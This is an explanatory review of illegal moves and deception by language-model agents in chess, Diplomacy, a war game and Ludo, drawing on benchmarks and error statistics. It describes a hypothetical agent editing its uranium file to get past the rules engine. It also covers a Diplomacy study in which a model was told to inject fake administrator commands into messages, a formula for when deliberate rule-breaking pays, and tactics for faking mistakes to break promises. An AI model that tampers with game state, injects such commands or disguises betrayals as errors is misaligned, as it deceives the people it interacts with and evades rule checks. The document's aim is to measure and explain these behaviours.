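# Illegal moves and deception by language model agents in strategy games

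## What counts as an illegal move and what counts as deception

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Researchers also have them play strategy games. Software describes the position in words, the model replies with a move, and the software carries it out. These agents have played chess, card games, war games and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then all submit their orders at the same time. They sometimes mislead other players or submit moves that the rules forbid, such as a chess move that leaves their own king in check.

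An agent that lies to its rivals and also submits forbidden moves may be cheating, overreaching or confused. The two behaviours do not necessarily reflect a single tendency. A rules check normally stops a forbidden move before it takes effect, while many games allow lying. Evidence is needed to establish whether the two go together, but the relevant studies use words like "invalid", "bluff" and "betrayal" for quite different events.

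### One turn, step by step

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a two-player war game whose turns illustrate the usual sequence. Each player has a base on a board of 13 by 7 squares and wins mainly by destroying the other base, either with tanks or with a nuclear bomb. Fog of war hides everything outside the range of a player's own units and buildings. Each player's stock of uranium, which is needed to build the bomb, stays secret for the whole match.

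At the start of each turn, the harness, which is the software between the model and the game, sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the part of the board that its side can see, the results of its previous turn (including which actions failed) and the recent messages between the two sides. The model has no other memory of the match, because the harness calls it afresh every turn. It replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with up to three actions and a short message to the opponent. If the harness can read the reply, the rules engine checks the actions against the rules one at a time, in the order listed, and applies or rejects each.

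Output is malformed when the harness cannot find a move in it, for example because the reply breaks off before its closing bracket. An illegal move is one that the engine can read but the rules forbid. Ricci's prompt warns of a typical case, in which a model moves its scout and then, in the same reply, orders a building on a square that only the scout could see. The engine refuses the order because the square is back in the fog once the scout has left. The order could have gone through if the model had listed the building first, so it is hard to see the mistake as an attempt to cheat.

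Some studies count illegal moves separately from malformed replies. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), for example, separates attempts at forbidden chess moves from replies that select no valid action at all. Other studies combine the two as "invalid actions". In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 20 troops among three battlefields. A reply that puts nine troops on each field is readable but illegal, because it uses 27 troops. A reply that discusses the battlefields but never gives numbers is malformed. A table of invalid actions may count these as two errors without distinguishing them.

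The same harness delivers a bluff without any error. In Ricci's game, a player with 11 units of uranium can write that its bomb is ready, although a launch requires 25 units. No rule requires the message to be true.

Tampering bypasses the rules check. An agent that can also run commands on the computer hosting the match could open the file that stores its uranium count and change 11 to 25. If its silo were ready and it had found the enemy base, its next launch would pass every check the engine makes, and the log might contain only legal moves. A low count of illegal moves is therefore no evidence against tampering.

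Some messages fall somewhere between deception and tampering. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) told a model playing Turkey that it could insert a secret command into its messages, worded as an administrator's order, and that the recipients would obey. The harness treated this as an ordinary diplomatic message, but the message targeted the rival model's habit of following instructions rather than its judgement of the board. Because the experimenters suggested the tactic, the case shows what such a message can do but is not evidence that models think of sending one unprompted.

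### What the harness does with an error

When a model makes an illegal move, the harness may prompt the model again, discard the move, substitute a default or declare a forfeit. This choice can change the recorded rate of illegal moves more than switching models would.

In *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model may retry an illegal move up to ten times before it loses automatically. Kolasani and colleagues allow three attempts at each step of a conversation and ten steps for each chess move. How retries affect the illegal-move rate depends on which replies the researchers count. If 30 of a model's first tries are illegal and one retry each corrects 27 of them, researchers would count 30 errors among the first tries but only three among the final moves.

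Discarding illegal moves leaves a cleaner record. In Ricci's game, the engine drops an illegal action, the player loses one of its three actions for the turn, and the error is counted once. If a reply is malformed, the harness requests a new one, up to three attempts in all, and doesn't count the failures as illegal moves. A model that often writes broken JSON can therefore still have a low illegal-move rate.

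Some studies substitute a default legal move for an illegal one, and play continues as if the model had chosen it. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game, replaces each unreadable or illegal reply with a random legal move and counts the replacements. Duffy and colleagues retry first, then substitute "hold", an order to stay put. Without a count of substitutions, the results don't show the errors. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used in *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report on a large tournament for language model agents, players choose to cooperate or defect, and the software turned every invalid choice into "cooperate". The tournament recorded no errors in that game, and *MINDGAMES* attributes the absence of forfeits partly to this default.

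Forfeiture is the harshest penalty for an illegal move and makes the error easiest to see. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test on Chinese chess, scores a game as lost when the model submits an invalid action or no command. In the *MINDGAMES* tournament, one illegal clue ended a game of Codenames, a word game for two teams. Ending a game early also removes the later moves from the record. If a model errs mostly in long, complicated positions, the record will lack the moves it handles worst. Each forfeit also gives the opponent a win, and *MINDGAMES* warns of an "error-survival confound", in which an agent can climb the rankings simply by staying in the game while its opponents make game-ending errors.

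A harness can also prevent errors. Yao and colleagues, Duffy and colleagues and *Alpha-Kitten* all put a list of legal moves in the prompt, and in *LLM CHESS* the model can request one. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) restricts some agents to legal moves. Those agents made no invalid moves, while small models that wrote their moves freely had an invalid rate of 98%. To a reader who didn't know about the restriction, this would look like a huge difference in how well the agents follow the rules.

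### Three rates

The usual illegal-move rate is the number of illegal moves divided by the number submitted. A per-turn rate is the share of turns that contain at least one illegal move. The two are equal in chess without retries, where each turn is one move, but can differ when a turn includes several moves. If each move has an independent 3% chance of being illegal, a three-move turn has about a 9% chance of containing an illegal move, and a Diplomacy turn with orders for ten units has about a 26% chance. A player with a large army will therefore look less reliable per turn than a player with a small one, even if both write orders equally well.

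The rate per game lost to illegality is the share of all games that end in defeat because of illegal moves. It depends heavily on the forfeit rule and on how the illegal moves are spread across games. Suppose an agent makes 50 moves in each of 20 games, and 30 of its 1,000 moves are illegal, a rate of 3% per move. Suppose also that two illegal moves forfeit a game and, for simplicity, that the organisers apply this rule only after every game has been played to the end. The agent then forfeits one game if all 30 illegal moves fall in the same game, but 15 of the 20 if they fall two to a game.

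The likely figure is in between. When every move carries the same independent 3% risk, the chance of at least two errors in a game of 50 moves is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.03 × 0.97⁴⁹ ≈ 0.44,

which comes to about nine games in 20. A stricter rule, under which the first error forfeits, would cost the agent about 16 games. Colonel Blotto in the *MINDGAMES* tournament used a milder rule: only two invalid actions in a row lost the game. Under that rule the agent would lose fewer than one game in 20 on average. Real errors are probably not independent, since a model that has misread the position is likely to misread it again a moment later, and this would make two in a row more common than the formula implies. Still, "3% of moves" and "nearly half of games" can describe exactly the same play.

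### Lies, bluffs and broken promises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

A false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. An agent that writes "you have no tanks in the north" because it saw none there three turns ago is working from old information. An agent can also deceive with a true statement, for example by building a mine and a missile silo in the same turn and reporting only the mine.

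However, this definition is hard to apply to language models. It requires the speaker to have beliefs and intentions, and it is disputed whether models have any. It also requires the speaker to believe that the listener is a person, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can knowingly lie to a robot under this definition. Read strictly, the definition might not count any false statement between two language models in a Diplomacy match as a lie.

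Writers on AI have mostly defined deception by its effects. *AI Deception* (2023) calls a system deceptive when it systematically causes others to form false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. *AI Deception* (2025) looks for signals that lead a receiver to a false belief and then to an action that benefits the system. Neither definition requires proof of intent. The word "systematically" matters in the 2023 definition because a single false report about tanks proves little, whereas a long run of false reports that all favour the sender is hard to attribute to bad memory. Deception in this sense means leading another player to a false belief in order to gain, where "in order to" refers to the pattern of play and not to an observed mental state.

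A player bluffs by pretending to be stronger than they are. A bluff can be a lie only if the player puts it into words, because marching tanks towards a border makes no statement. In games that allow bluffing, it is deception without rule-breaking, and a skilled player may bluff often.

Marsili's *Lying by promising* extends the traditional definition of lying to insincere promises, so a player lies when it promises support it does not intend to give. Researchers can observe the moves that follow, but these do not reliably show whether the promise was sincere when the player made it. Suppose Germany promises to support an English move into Belgium, and no support arrives. Germany may never have meant to help, or it may have changed its mind after France offered a better deal. It may also have ordered the support from an army in Munich, which does not border Belgium, so the engine rejected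 the order as illegal.

All three can be recorded as the same broken promise. Duffy and colleagues use one language model to find promises in the messages and another to check them against the next set of orders, and they count a failure to act as a breach. Such a procedure may record an illegal order as a betrayal. Substituting a default move can cause the opposite error. If the software replaces a garbled reply with "cooperate", a player who meant to defect appears to have kept its word. Some correlation between illegal moves and measured deception could therefore result solely from how moves are recorded and classified.

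Logs rarely show what an agent intended. Ricci found that agents seldom mentioned building a silo in the message they sent that turn, but concludes that the design cannot distinguish concealment from forgetting, since the prompt did not require a message and a model handling three actions may just have left the silo out. Explicit claims are almost as hard to interpret. In one of Ricci's matches, a model that had 24 uranium threatened its rival with the words "I have 25 uranium now and my silo is operational", and the rival accepted a draw. The number might be a lie or a mistake, or it might be a forecast, since uranium mines produce every turn and the opponent reads each message a turn late. Harnesses that keep a private diary for the model, as that of Duffy and colleagues does, offer better evidence, but the model also writes the diary, and what it writes may not match whatever led to the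 move.

### Four explanations of an illegal move

Weak rule-following means the model fails to apply the rules reliably, even with the rules in the prompt and the whole position visible. Poor belief tracking means the model can apply the rules but misjudges a changing, partly hidden position. Aggressive play that overreaches means a preference for attack and risk leads the model to order attacks the position does not permit. Deliberate rule-breaking means the model recognises that a move is forbidden and submits it anyway, expecting to gain by it.

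The same illegal order can have several explanations. For example, a model might order a tank to fire at a square that it cannot currently see. The model may have ignored the visibility rule, relied on the old position of an enemy that has since moved, or prioritized the attack without checking the range. It may also have broken the rule deliberately, but that explanation makes sense only if a shot that the engine will reject could still have helped.

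## When an illegal move could help a player

Deliberate rule-breaking needs a motive, and a rules engine that rejects every illegal move takes away the obvious one. A player could still gain if the move got past the referee, if the refusal revealed something, or if the attempt influenced the other players, usually by misleading them. A player who weighs those gains against the costs should attempt an illegal move only if

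pG + I + M > L + (1 − p)C.

Here p is the chance that the illegal move takes effect, and G is its value if it does. I is the average value of what the player learns from the referee's response, and M is the value of the attempt's effect on the other players. On the right, L is the value of the best legal move, which the player gives up, and C is the penalty for a refused move. G and L are both measured relative to the position that follows a refusal with no penalty. If the harness allows a retry, the player loses its legal move only when the illegal one takes effect, so pL replaces L.

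In a hypothetical war game, the best legal tank move would add 4 percentage points to a player's chance of winning, while an illegal shot at the enemy base would add 20 if it took effect. A strict engine always discards the shot, so p is 0. If the refusal reveals nothing and the opponent never hears of it, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 4. Doubling the shot's value would leave the left side at 0, because that value is multiplied by p.

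If a lax engine fails to catch three illegal shots in ten, the left side becomes 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is more than 4, so the shot is worth taking. A penalty of 5 points for each refused shot would raise the right side to 4 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.5, and the shot would no longer be worth taking. The player breaks even at p = 0.2 without the penalty and at p = 0.36 with it.

The player acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. A model could deliberately break the rules under a strict engine because it expects a lax one, especially if the prompt doesn't specify what happens to illegal moves.

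In ordinary chess under a strict harness, a player has almost no reason to make an illegal move deliberately. In *Game Arena* (2026), where language models play one another, the harness responds to an illegal chess move only with a message that the move is invalid, and a model that fails four times in a row loses the game. Both players can see the whole board, so a rejected move reveals nothing about the opponent and just uses up one of the four attempts.

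### Learning from a refusal

In Kriegspiel, a form of chess, each player sees only their own pieces. An umpire who sees both sides declares each attempted move legal or illegal, and if the move is illegal, the player tries again.

In *Lloyd Shapley and Chess with Imperfect Information*, Matros (2017) works through an endgame that Shapley, a game theorist, once set him. White has a king and a pawn on d6, Black has only a king, and both players know the starting position. In ordinary chess Black draws easily. In Kriegspiel, Black's king retreats to d8, White's king steps to either c6 or e6, and Black has to guess which side to defend. If White's king is on e6, White then tries to move it to e7. If Black guessed wrong, the move is legal and the pawn goes on to become a queen. If Black guessed right and stands on e8, the umpire refuses the move, and White goes back to the starting position to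 try again. The chance that Black guesses right ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand. Black can avoid the guess by going to e8 first and d8 second, so White must also push the pawn occasionally to beat that defence.

The refusal carries no penalty and White keeps the turn, so the attempt is worthwhile even if it reveals only a little. White isn't cheating, because such attempts are an expected part of the game and White does not know in advance whether the move is legal. In *Kriegspiel*, a set of rules from Cincinnati, Moeser (1977) calls these attempts "tries" and says their main purpose is to find out the real position.

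The referee gives a different answer when a player tries a move that the player must know is impossible. Moeser's referee calls "Nonsense", and the 1950 rules of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, prescribe "hell, no!" (reprinted by Matros). The different answer matters because both players hear the announcements. If the referee answered a hopeless pawn capture with a plain "no", the opponent might conclude that the player still had plenty of pieces. Moeser complains that some enthusiasts leave out the "Nonsense" call, which lets a player use the referee to deceive the opponent. Bodlaender's *Kriegspiel*, another set of rules, calls it bad manners to try moves that are knowingly impossible. Such attempts are a clear case of using an illegal move to deceive an opponent without any conversation.

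Probing can also reveal information to the opponent. Under the RAND rules, a player may ask how many refusals the opponent received on the previous move, so M can be negative.

Hidden pieces alone do not make probing useful. In Fog of War chess, players see every square to which their pieces can legally move. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) notes that both sides therefore always know exactly which moves are legal, so a refusal would tell them nothing new. In Ricci's war game, the engine refuses any attempt to build on a fogged square, whatever is standing there, so the refusal does not reveal what the square contains. Anyone interpreting an illegal move as a probe first needs to check that the refusal could have told the player something new.

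### Useful defaults and missing referees

Some games treat an illegal move as a pass. In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, players inspect a three-by-three block of squares before each move. *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2024) explains that they often still cannot tell whether the move they want is legal. If a pawn tries to advance into a hidden enemy piece, the turn goes to the opponent. *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2018) points out that passing can be an advantage because it leaves the opponent less certain of the position. But players may also pass openly, so they don't need an illegal move to get that advantage.

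A default rewards an illegal move only if no legal move has the same effect. Ordinary chess has no pass, and in some endgames every legal move worsens the player's position. L is then negative. A harness that turned illegal moves into passes would let the player avoid this, and a model could exploit that.

In Diplomacy, a unit given an illegal order usually holds. In *A Rulebook Dilemma*, Berch describes a 1984 ruling in which France ordered a fleet in the Mid-Atlantic to move to Holland, which it could not reach, while two other French fleets supported it in place. The gamemaster treated the fleet as holding, so the support added to its strength and an attack by three enemy fleets failed. Berch disagrees with the ruling because a unit ordered to move cannot receive support in place, and on his reading France would have lost the position. A legal hold order would have kept the position under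 either interpretation, so the ruling protected France from its error but gave it no advantage over ordering the fleet to hold. The treatment of illegal orders can also vary in software. In *The DPjudge Adjudication Algorithm*, a game option determines whether an army ordered to convoy through a non-existent fleet holds or is only marked "no convoy".

Without a referee, an illegal move may take effect. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) makes the gamemaster optional. Players read out their own orders while the others check that they match what was written. A fleet in Rome cannot legally move to Venice, because the two provinces touch by land but not along the coast. If a player orders this move and nobody at the table remembers the rule, the order may stand, and p is the chance that everyone misses it.

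An automated referee blocks that route even when it seems lax. Szykman explains in *No Press Diplomacy* that the programs that run Diplomacy by email accept some illegal orders and print them in the results, but still resolve the turn by the rules. Players in games without messages use these orders to communicate. For example, ordering a fleet to convoy a neighbour's army to Switzerland, which no unit may enter, is a recognised offer of peace. The order is deliberately illegal and has a positive M, but it is not deceptive.

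### Deliberate mistakes in Diplomacy

Under the Diplomacy rules that Wizards of the Coast publishes, a unit with an illegal order stays in place. A legal order written by mistake still takes effect, and so does a badly written order that can have only one meaning. A faulty order carries no further penalty. Agreements between players are not binding, so a player can break a promise with a legal order.

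A player fakes a mistake to keep the ally's trust. An ally who might retaliate against a betrayal may keep cooperating after what looks like an error in writing the order. M is the value of that continued cooperation, and it can exceed L when the player did not want to carry out the promised order.

*The Ethics of Diplomacy* (2020), a series by an experienced player, calls this "The Deliberate Mistake" and suggests leaving out the coast from an order that requires one. This works on Playdiplomacy, which lets players enter any order, but not on webDiplomacy, which offers only legal ones.

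Honest mistakes are common enough that a player could pass off a deliberate illegal move as one. Mead and Birsan's *Mis-Orders in Face-to-Face Tournaments* describes two unintentional errors by world-class players. On the top board of the 2007 world championship, the player controlling Russia tried to move a fleet from St Petersburg to the Baltic, which is too far. At the European championship a few weeks later, a player forgot to name a coast in Bulgaria on the last turn and lost a supply centre, one of the provinces that decide the game.

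Mead and Birsan distinguish real errors from deliberate ones by asking who benefited and whether the player is clever enough to have planned it. They consider a misorder that loses the player supply centres a real error. When a misorder hurts an ally or spares an enemy, they put the chance that it was intentional at about 80%, and higher for veterans than for beginners. They estimated this figure from experience and could not check what the players intended. Still, it would be easy to check who benefited from illegal orders in a language model's match logs. Confusion should lead to illegal orders whether or not the player had promised the move, while faked mistakes should occur mostly when the player had reason to break a promise.

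Players disagree about how well the trick works. When salmoneous, in *Do Deliberate Misorders Ever Work?*, asked an internet newsgroup, several replied that it works face to face if a player uses it sparingly. One had stopped believing opponents who claimed a mistake practically every time they lied. Another would never try it on a critical move, because an ally who has asked for a big favour will not accept that it failed by accident. Mary Kuhner thought it a poor way to treat a main ally, who loses faith in a partner who plays badly even if the excuse is believed. She preferred to use it on third parties. For example, two powers that have secretly made peace can deliberately get an order wrong on their shared border and appear to be at war for another turn. If the trick stops working this quickly with repeated use, a skilled deceiver would add only a few faulty orders, and a model that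 gets a large share of its orders wrong is probably not doing so to deceive.

Many of these faked mistakes are also legal moves. One reply in the newsgroup describes promising to support an attack on Bulgaria ("Bul") but writing Budapest ("Bud"). Hazelton, in *To Stab or Not To Stab?*, suggests a similar slip between Heligoland and Holland, and recommends convoys as the easiest orders to bungle and explain away. Partridge, in *Duh! Diplomacy*, describes an apparent blunder in which an Italian and a French army each supported the other into Prussia, so neither moved. Russia then drove the Italian army back into Munich, from where it attacked France on the next turn. These deceptions would not show up in a count of illegal moves or be prevented by a list of legal ones.

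### How aggressive play raises the rate

A player can also submit more illegal moves by attempting harder moves. Szykman lists the conditions that the email programs check. A hold order needs only a unit in the named province. An ordinary move must also go to an adjacent province, suit the type of unit and avoid Switzerland, which makes four conditions. An army that crosses two seas by convoy has eight: the unit must exist and be an army, the start and the destination must both be coastal, and each of the two provinces between them must be water and contain a fleet. For a support order, the supporting unit must also be able to enter the province where it gives support, a condition that players often miss.

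Suppose a model gets each condition right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will then make errors in 2% of its holds, about 8% of its ordinary moves and about 15% of its two-sea convoys. With six holds and four moves per ten orders, its illegal-move rate is about 4%. If a prompt to play aggressively changes the mix to one hold, six moves and three two-sea convoys, the rate rises to about 9%, even though the model is still 98% accurate on each condition and isn't trying to break the rules.

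Human errors show a similar pattern. Mead and Birsan emailed top tournament players to ask about their most common misorders in the first autumn turn. The most common answer, by a wide margin, was England's attempts to reach Norway, which often combine a convoy with support. Beginners tend to order moves that are too long, such as a fleet from Brest to Portugal in one turn. The poll was informal, but the mistakes it found are the ones we would expect if orders that must meet more conditions go wrong more often.

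Researchers can separate this effect from overreaching by comparing the share of illegal orders within each type of order. If aggression only changes the mix of orders, the model will attack more often, but the same share of its attacks will be illegal. That share will rise if aggression makes the model less careful about checking which attacks are possible.

### What each explanation predicts

The table applies this reasoning to the four explanations from the previous section. The first four rows give the expected change in the illegal-move rate, and the last row gives the expected content of the model's private reasoning.

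| | Weak rule-following | Poor belief tracking | Aggressive play that overreaches | Deliberate rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt includes a legal-move list | Large fall | Large fall | Fall, if the model checks its attacks against the list | Little change, though a mistake becomes harder to plead |
| Position grows more complex | Rise | Rise, steepest when the position is hidden or changes fast | Rise, if there are more targets | No clear change |
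| Penalties rise | Little change, apart from extra care | Little change, apart from extra care | Fall, if the model weighs the risk | Fall |
| Forbidden move would be worth more | No change | No change | Rise | Rise, if the model thinks the move might get through |
| Private reasoning | Wrong or missing rules | Right rules, wrong position | Attention to the target, little checking | Recognition that the move is illegal, and a hoped-for gain |

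Weak rule-following and poor belief tracking make nearly the same predictions. A list of legal moves corrects both, because the model no longer needs to know the rules or the position to pick a legal move. Showing the model the whole board separates them better, since this helps only a model that had lost track of the position. The list has to be optional, because if the harness accepts only listed moves, the illegal-move rate drops to zero under every explanation. In a game like Kriegspiel, the list would also reveal what a player could otherwise learn only by probing, so even a fall in deliberate illegal attempts would be ambiguous.

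Aggressive players and deliberate cheats should both respond to penalties and to the value of the forbidden move, so a model that breaks the rules more when the prize is bigger is not necessarily cheating. A strict engine helps to distinguish them. If the model knows that illegal moves always fail, a bigger prize gives it no reason to cheat, but may still lead an aggressive model to order an impossible attack. Faked mistakes need a different test, because their value depends on the promise the player wants to escape, not on the forbidden move.

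Private reasoning is the most direct evidence of deliberate rule-breaking, provided it both identifies the move as illegal and gives the intended benefit. The absence of such statements is much weaker evidence that the violation was accidental, because a model may leave its motive out of the text, and one that never checked the rules will not mention them either.

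## Illegal moves in games without negotiation

Players who exchange no messages make no promises, so they have no reason to disguise a betrayal as a mistake. In chess, Ludo and similar games with a strict rules engine, a model gains almost nothing from an illegal move, so the error rates can serve as a baseline for ordinary mistakes. Published rates of invalid actions range from zero to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the prompt contains and how the harness counts invalid actions.

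### Unreadable replies in chess

In the chess study that Kolasani and colleagues published in December 2025, each model played black, usually for 30 games, against an opponent that played random legal moves. Before sending a command to make its move, the model could request the board or a list of legal moves from the harness. If the move was illegal, the harness returned an error message with the current position. If the harness could not find a command in the reply, it repeated the list of commands.

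The 76 models produced on average about 123 unreadable replies and 75 illegal moves for every 1,000 moves, so unreadable replies made up 62% of these errors. Counting both as illegal moves would make the illegal-move rate more than two and a half times as high.

Of the 76 models, 54 had games that ended abnormally. On average, 65% of these endings followed too many wrong replies, 14% came when the model used up its ten conversation steps without moving, and 21% came from technical errors such as timeouts. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that most failures happen because models cannot call the right commands. The endings alone don't establish this, because the largest category includes both unreadable replies and illegal moves. The 62 to 38 split is better evidence, although it averages over very different models.

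A model can also fail without breaking any rule of chess. Claude 3 Haiku lost all 30 of its games, 27 of them by using up the ten steps. Kolasani and colleagues attribute such endings mostly to loops in which a model repeatedly requests the board and the legal moves. A model stuck in a loop may submit hardly any illegal moves and still never finish a game.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in text before answering, lost 24% of their games by failing to follow the harness's instructions, compared with 72% for other models. Individual models varied widely. Thirty-five never completed a game, while GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5, which are not reasoning models, lost no games to such failures. Both reached the move limit in more than 90% of their games, so they could play legally for a long time, but usually without checkmating an opponent that moved at random.

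One of the study's side experiments suggests that some models could find better moves than their results implied but often failed to give them in the required form. On its own, DeepSeek-R1 completed 62% of its games and scored 32%, counting a draw as half a win. Kolasani and colleagues then passed its suggestions, along with those of two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini, to a GPT-4.1 model that wrote the final reply. This combination completed every game and scored 63%, well above what any of its members scored alone. The same arrangement with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of completed games from 74% to 100% and the score from 42% to 79%.

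### Recovering from an illegal move

In 2025, Yao and colleagues tested 14 models on tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess. The prompt listed the legal moves, and a model lost the game after ten illegal moves in a row. They report the number of illegal moves divided by the number of turns, and the share of games lost to illegal moves. The table gives some of their chess results. The paper labels both measures as percentages, but the values make sense only as fractions, so the table shows them multiplied by 100.

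| Model | Illegal moves per 100 turns | Games lost to illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 63.2 | 96.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.1 | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.5 | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.1 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.5 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.7 | 5.3% |
| o1-preview | 0 | 0% |

Qwen2.5 72B made about one illegal move for every four turns but lost only 7% of its games because of illegal moves. Yao and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which the model makes an illegal move, tries again and finds a legal one. Since it can find a legal move in the same position, it probably understands the game at least partly.

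The remaining losses show that the errors are not independent. If every attempt carried a 26.5% risk, ten failures in a row would occur about twice in a million turns. Qwen2.5 72B lost far more games than that would produce, so it must have kept failing in some positions. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the same pattern at a much lower rate. In games of 50 turns, it would make 0.85 illegal moves per game. Each forfeit requires ten illegal moves, so the 5.3% of games it forfeited would account for 0.53 of the 0.85, or more than half.

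Yao and colleagues see a clear link between a game's complexity and the number of illegal moves. Their figures support this for forfeits, which were rare outside chess. But only seven of the 14 models made more illegal moves per turn at chess than at tic-tac-toe. Llama 3 70B made 41 illegal moves per 100 turns at tic-tac-toe, where the only rule is to pick an empty square, and fewer than five at chess. Yao and colleagues suggest that models have trouble with moves that require two coordinates, which would explain why many did worse at tic-tac-toe than at Connect Four, where a move is a single column number. Such errors have more to do with writing down a move than with knowing the rules.

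### What a legal-move list changes

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of how a list of legal moves affects models' choices. It tested models on the same 1,000 chess positions with and without the list. In most runs, the model received the board in a standard text code. In "blindfold" runs, it received only the moves played so far, as a long conversation, and had to work out the board itself. The table shows how often each model chose a legal move. The remaining replies are best treated as invalid actions, since this measure does not separate illegal moves from malformed output.

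| Model | Board, no list | Board and list | Blindfold, no list | Blindfold and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 86.9% | 98.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 99.8% | 43.6% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 99.4% | 68.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 44.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 97.5% | 72.7% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 99.6% | 77.3% | 98.2% |
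| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 96.2% | | |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | 4.5% | 59.3% | | |

When the models could see the board, giving them a list of legal moves cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's invalid replies from 316 in 1,000 to four, and GPT-4.1's from 284 to 25. According to the table of predictions in the previous section, a list does little to stop a model that breaks the rules on purpose, so these large falls suggest that nearly all of the invalid replies were mistakes.

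Many of the models also know the rules well. In a separate test of 200 items, Liu and colleagues named a square and asked for the piece on it and all of that piece's legal moves. DeepSeek-R1 identified every piece, and 99% of the moves it listed were legal. Yet when it had to choose a move without a list of legal moves, it failed in 17.5% of positions. The tests used different positions, and some failures may have been replies that ran out of space before naming a move. Still, the gap suggests that a model can answer questions about the rules but fail to apply them while looking for a good move. Qwen3-8B did badly on both tests. In the test of the rules, it identified 36% of the pieces, and 14% of the moves it listed were legal.

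The blindfold runs help separate poor belief tracking from weak rule-following, because the rules and the positions stay the same. Without a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-R1's rate of legal moves fell from 82.5% to 44.6% when it could no longer see the board, and Doubao's fell from 90.7% to 43.6%. Liu and colleagues read the replies and found that both models tried to reconstruct the board but had great difficulty in long games. For these models, losing track of the position accounts for a large share of the blindfold errors.

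GPT-4.1 did no worse with the board hidden, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move in the conversation without rebuilding the position, while Claude seemed to reconstruct the board without writing much out. Since hiding the board made little difference to GPT-4.1, the model may not have used it much when it was visible.

Giving a model a list of legal moves does not remove every error. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct gave an invalid reply in about 41% of positions even with the list. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chess, its legal rate rose from 9.8% to 87.6% without a list but fell from 96.2% to 92.9% with one. With the list, the share of positions in which it found one of the three best moves still rose from 13% to 40%. The legal rate with a list may have fallen because the trained model relied more on its own analysis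 and less on the list.

In full games, the list improved models' ratings as well as the legality of their moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1819 with the list and 1616 without it, and GPT-4.1 was rated 1686 with it and 1623 without it. A player that chose legal moves at random reached 1524, higher than several models that had the list. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to forfeits by models that failed to produce a legal move. They also report many unreadable replies, and illegal-move rates above 5% for some models that had the list.

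Kolasani and colleagues measured how a list of legal moves affects scores, not legality. When they removed the command that requests the list, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random opponent fell from 63% to 37%, and o4-mini's fell from 95% to 87%. With 30 games per setting, o4-mini's drop is two and a half games. They write in one passage that o4-mini improved without the list, but they are comparing runs that showed the board in different formats. o4-mini also did better when it didn't have to ask for the list. Its score rose from 73% to 97% when the harness put the board and the legal moves in the prompt and left only the command to move.

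### Newer chess results

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Kolasani and colleagues write in their project description that o1, o3 and o4-mini had already become too strong for the random opponent in 2025, so they added a chess engine as a stronger one. The Spectator reported that most games in one chess event between language models ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, but a substantial number could still have ended in disqualification. Kaggle's Game Arena also allows several attempts before a forfeit, so counting its forfeits would miss most isolated errors.

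*ChessBench* (2026), a short document signed "Claude.ai" and dated July 28, gives second-hand figures for models from 2026 on a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark's "coherence" score multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games completed without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.810, Claude Fable 5 0.764 and o3 0.716.

Neither share can be lower than the product, so illegal moves spoiled at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games and at most 24% of Claude Fable 5's. If a model makes 40 moves per game and its errors are independent, an error rate of 0.2% per move would spoil about 8.5% of games, and a rate of 0.7% would spoil about 24%. These figures suggest that leading models in mid-2026 still made occasional illegal moves in chess, probably on fewer than one move in a hundred, though newer models have come out since July.

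The document also reports that giving "Claude Opus" a list of legal moves raised its legal-move rate from 8% to 73%, and it attributes the errors to a failure to keep track of the board. It does not specify the model's version or the number of positions. The result cannot establish the cause, as the document partly acknowledges, because a list helps both a model that has lost track of the board and one that knows the board but miscalculates the legal moves. Neither problem easily explains why 27% of moves were still not legal when the model only had to pick one from the list.

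### The finishing square in Ludo

An average rate of illegal moves can come almost entirely from violations of one rule. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six models on hand-built positions from Ludo, a race game in which each player rolls a die to move four pieces around the board. The prompt gave the rules, the roll and the position of every piece, but no list of legal moves. The model answered with the number of the piece to move and a one-line reason. Each position was a separate test, so an early error could not affect later moves.

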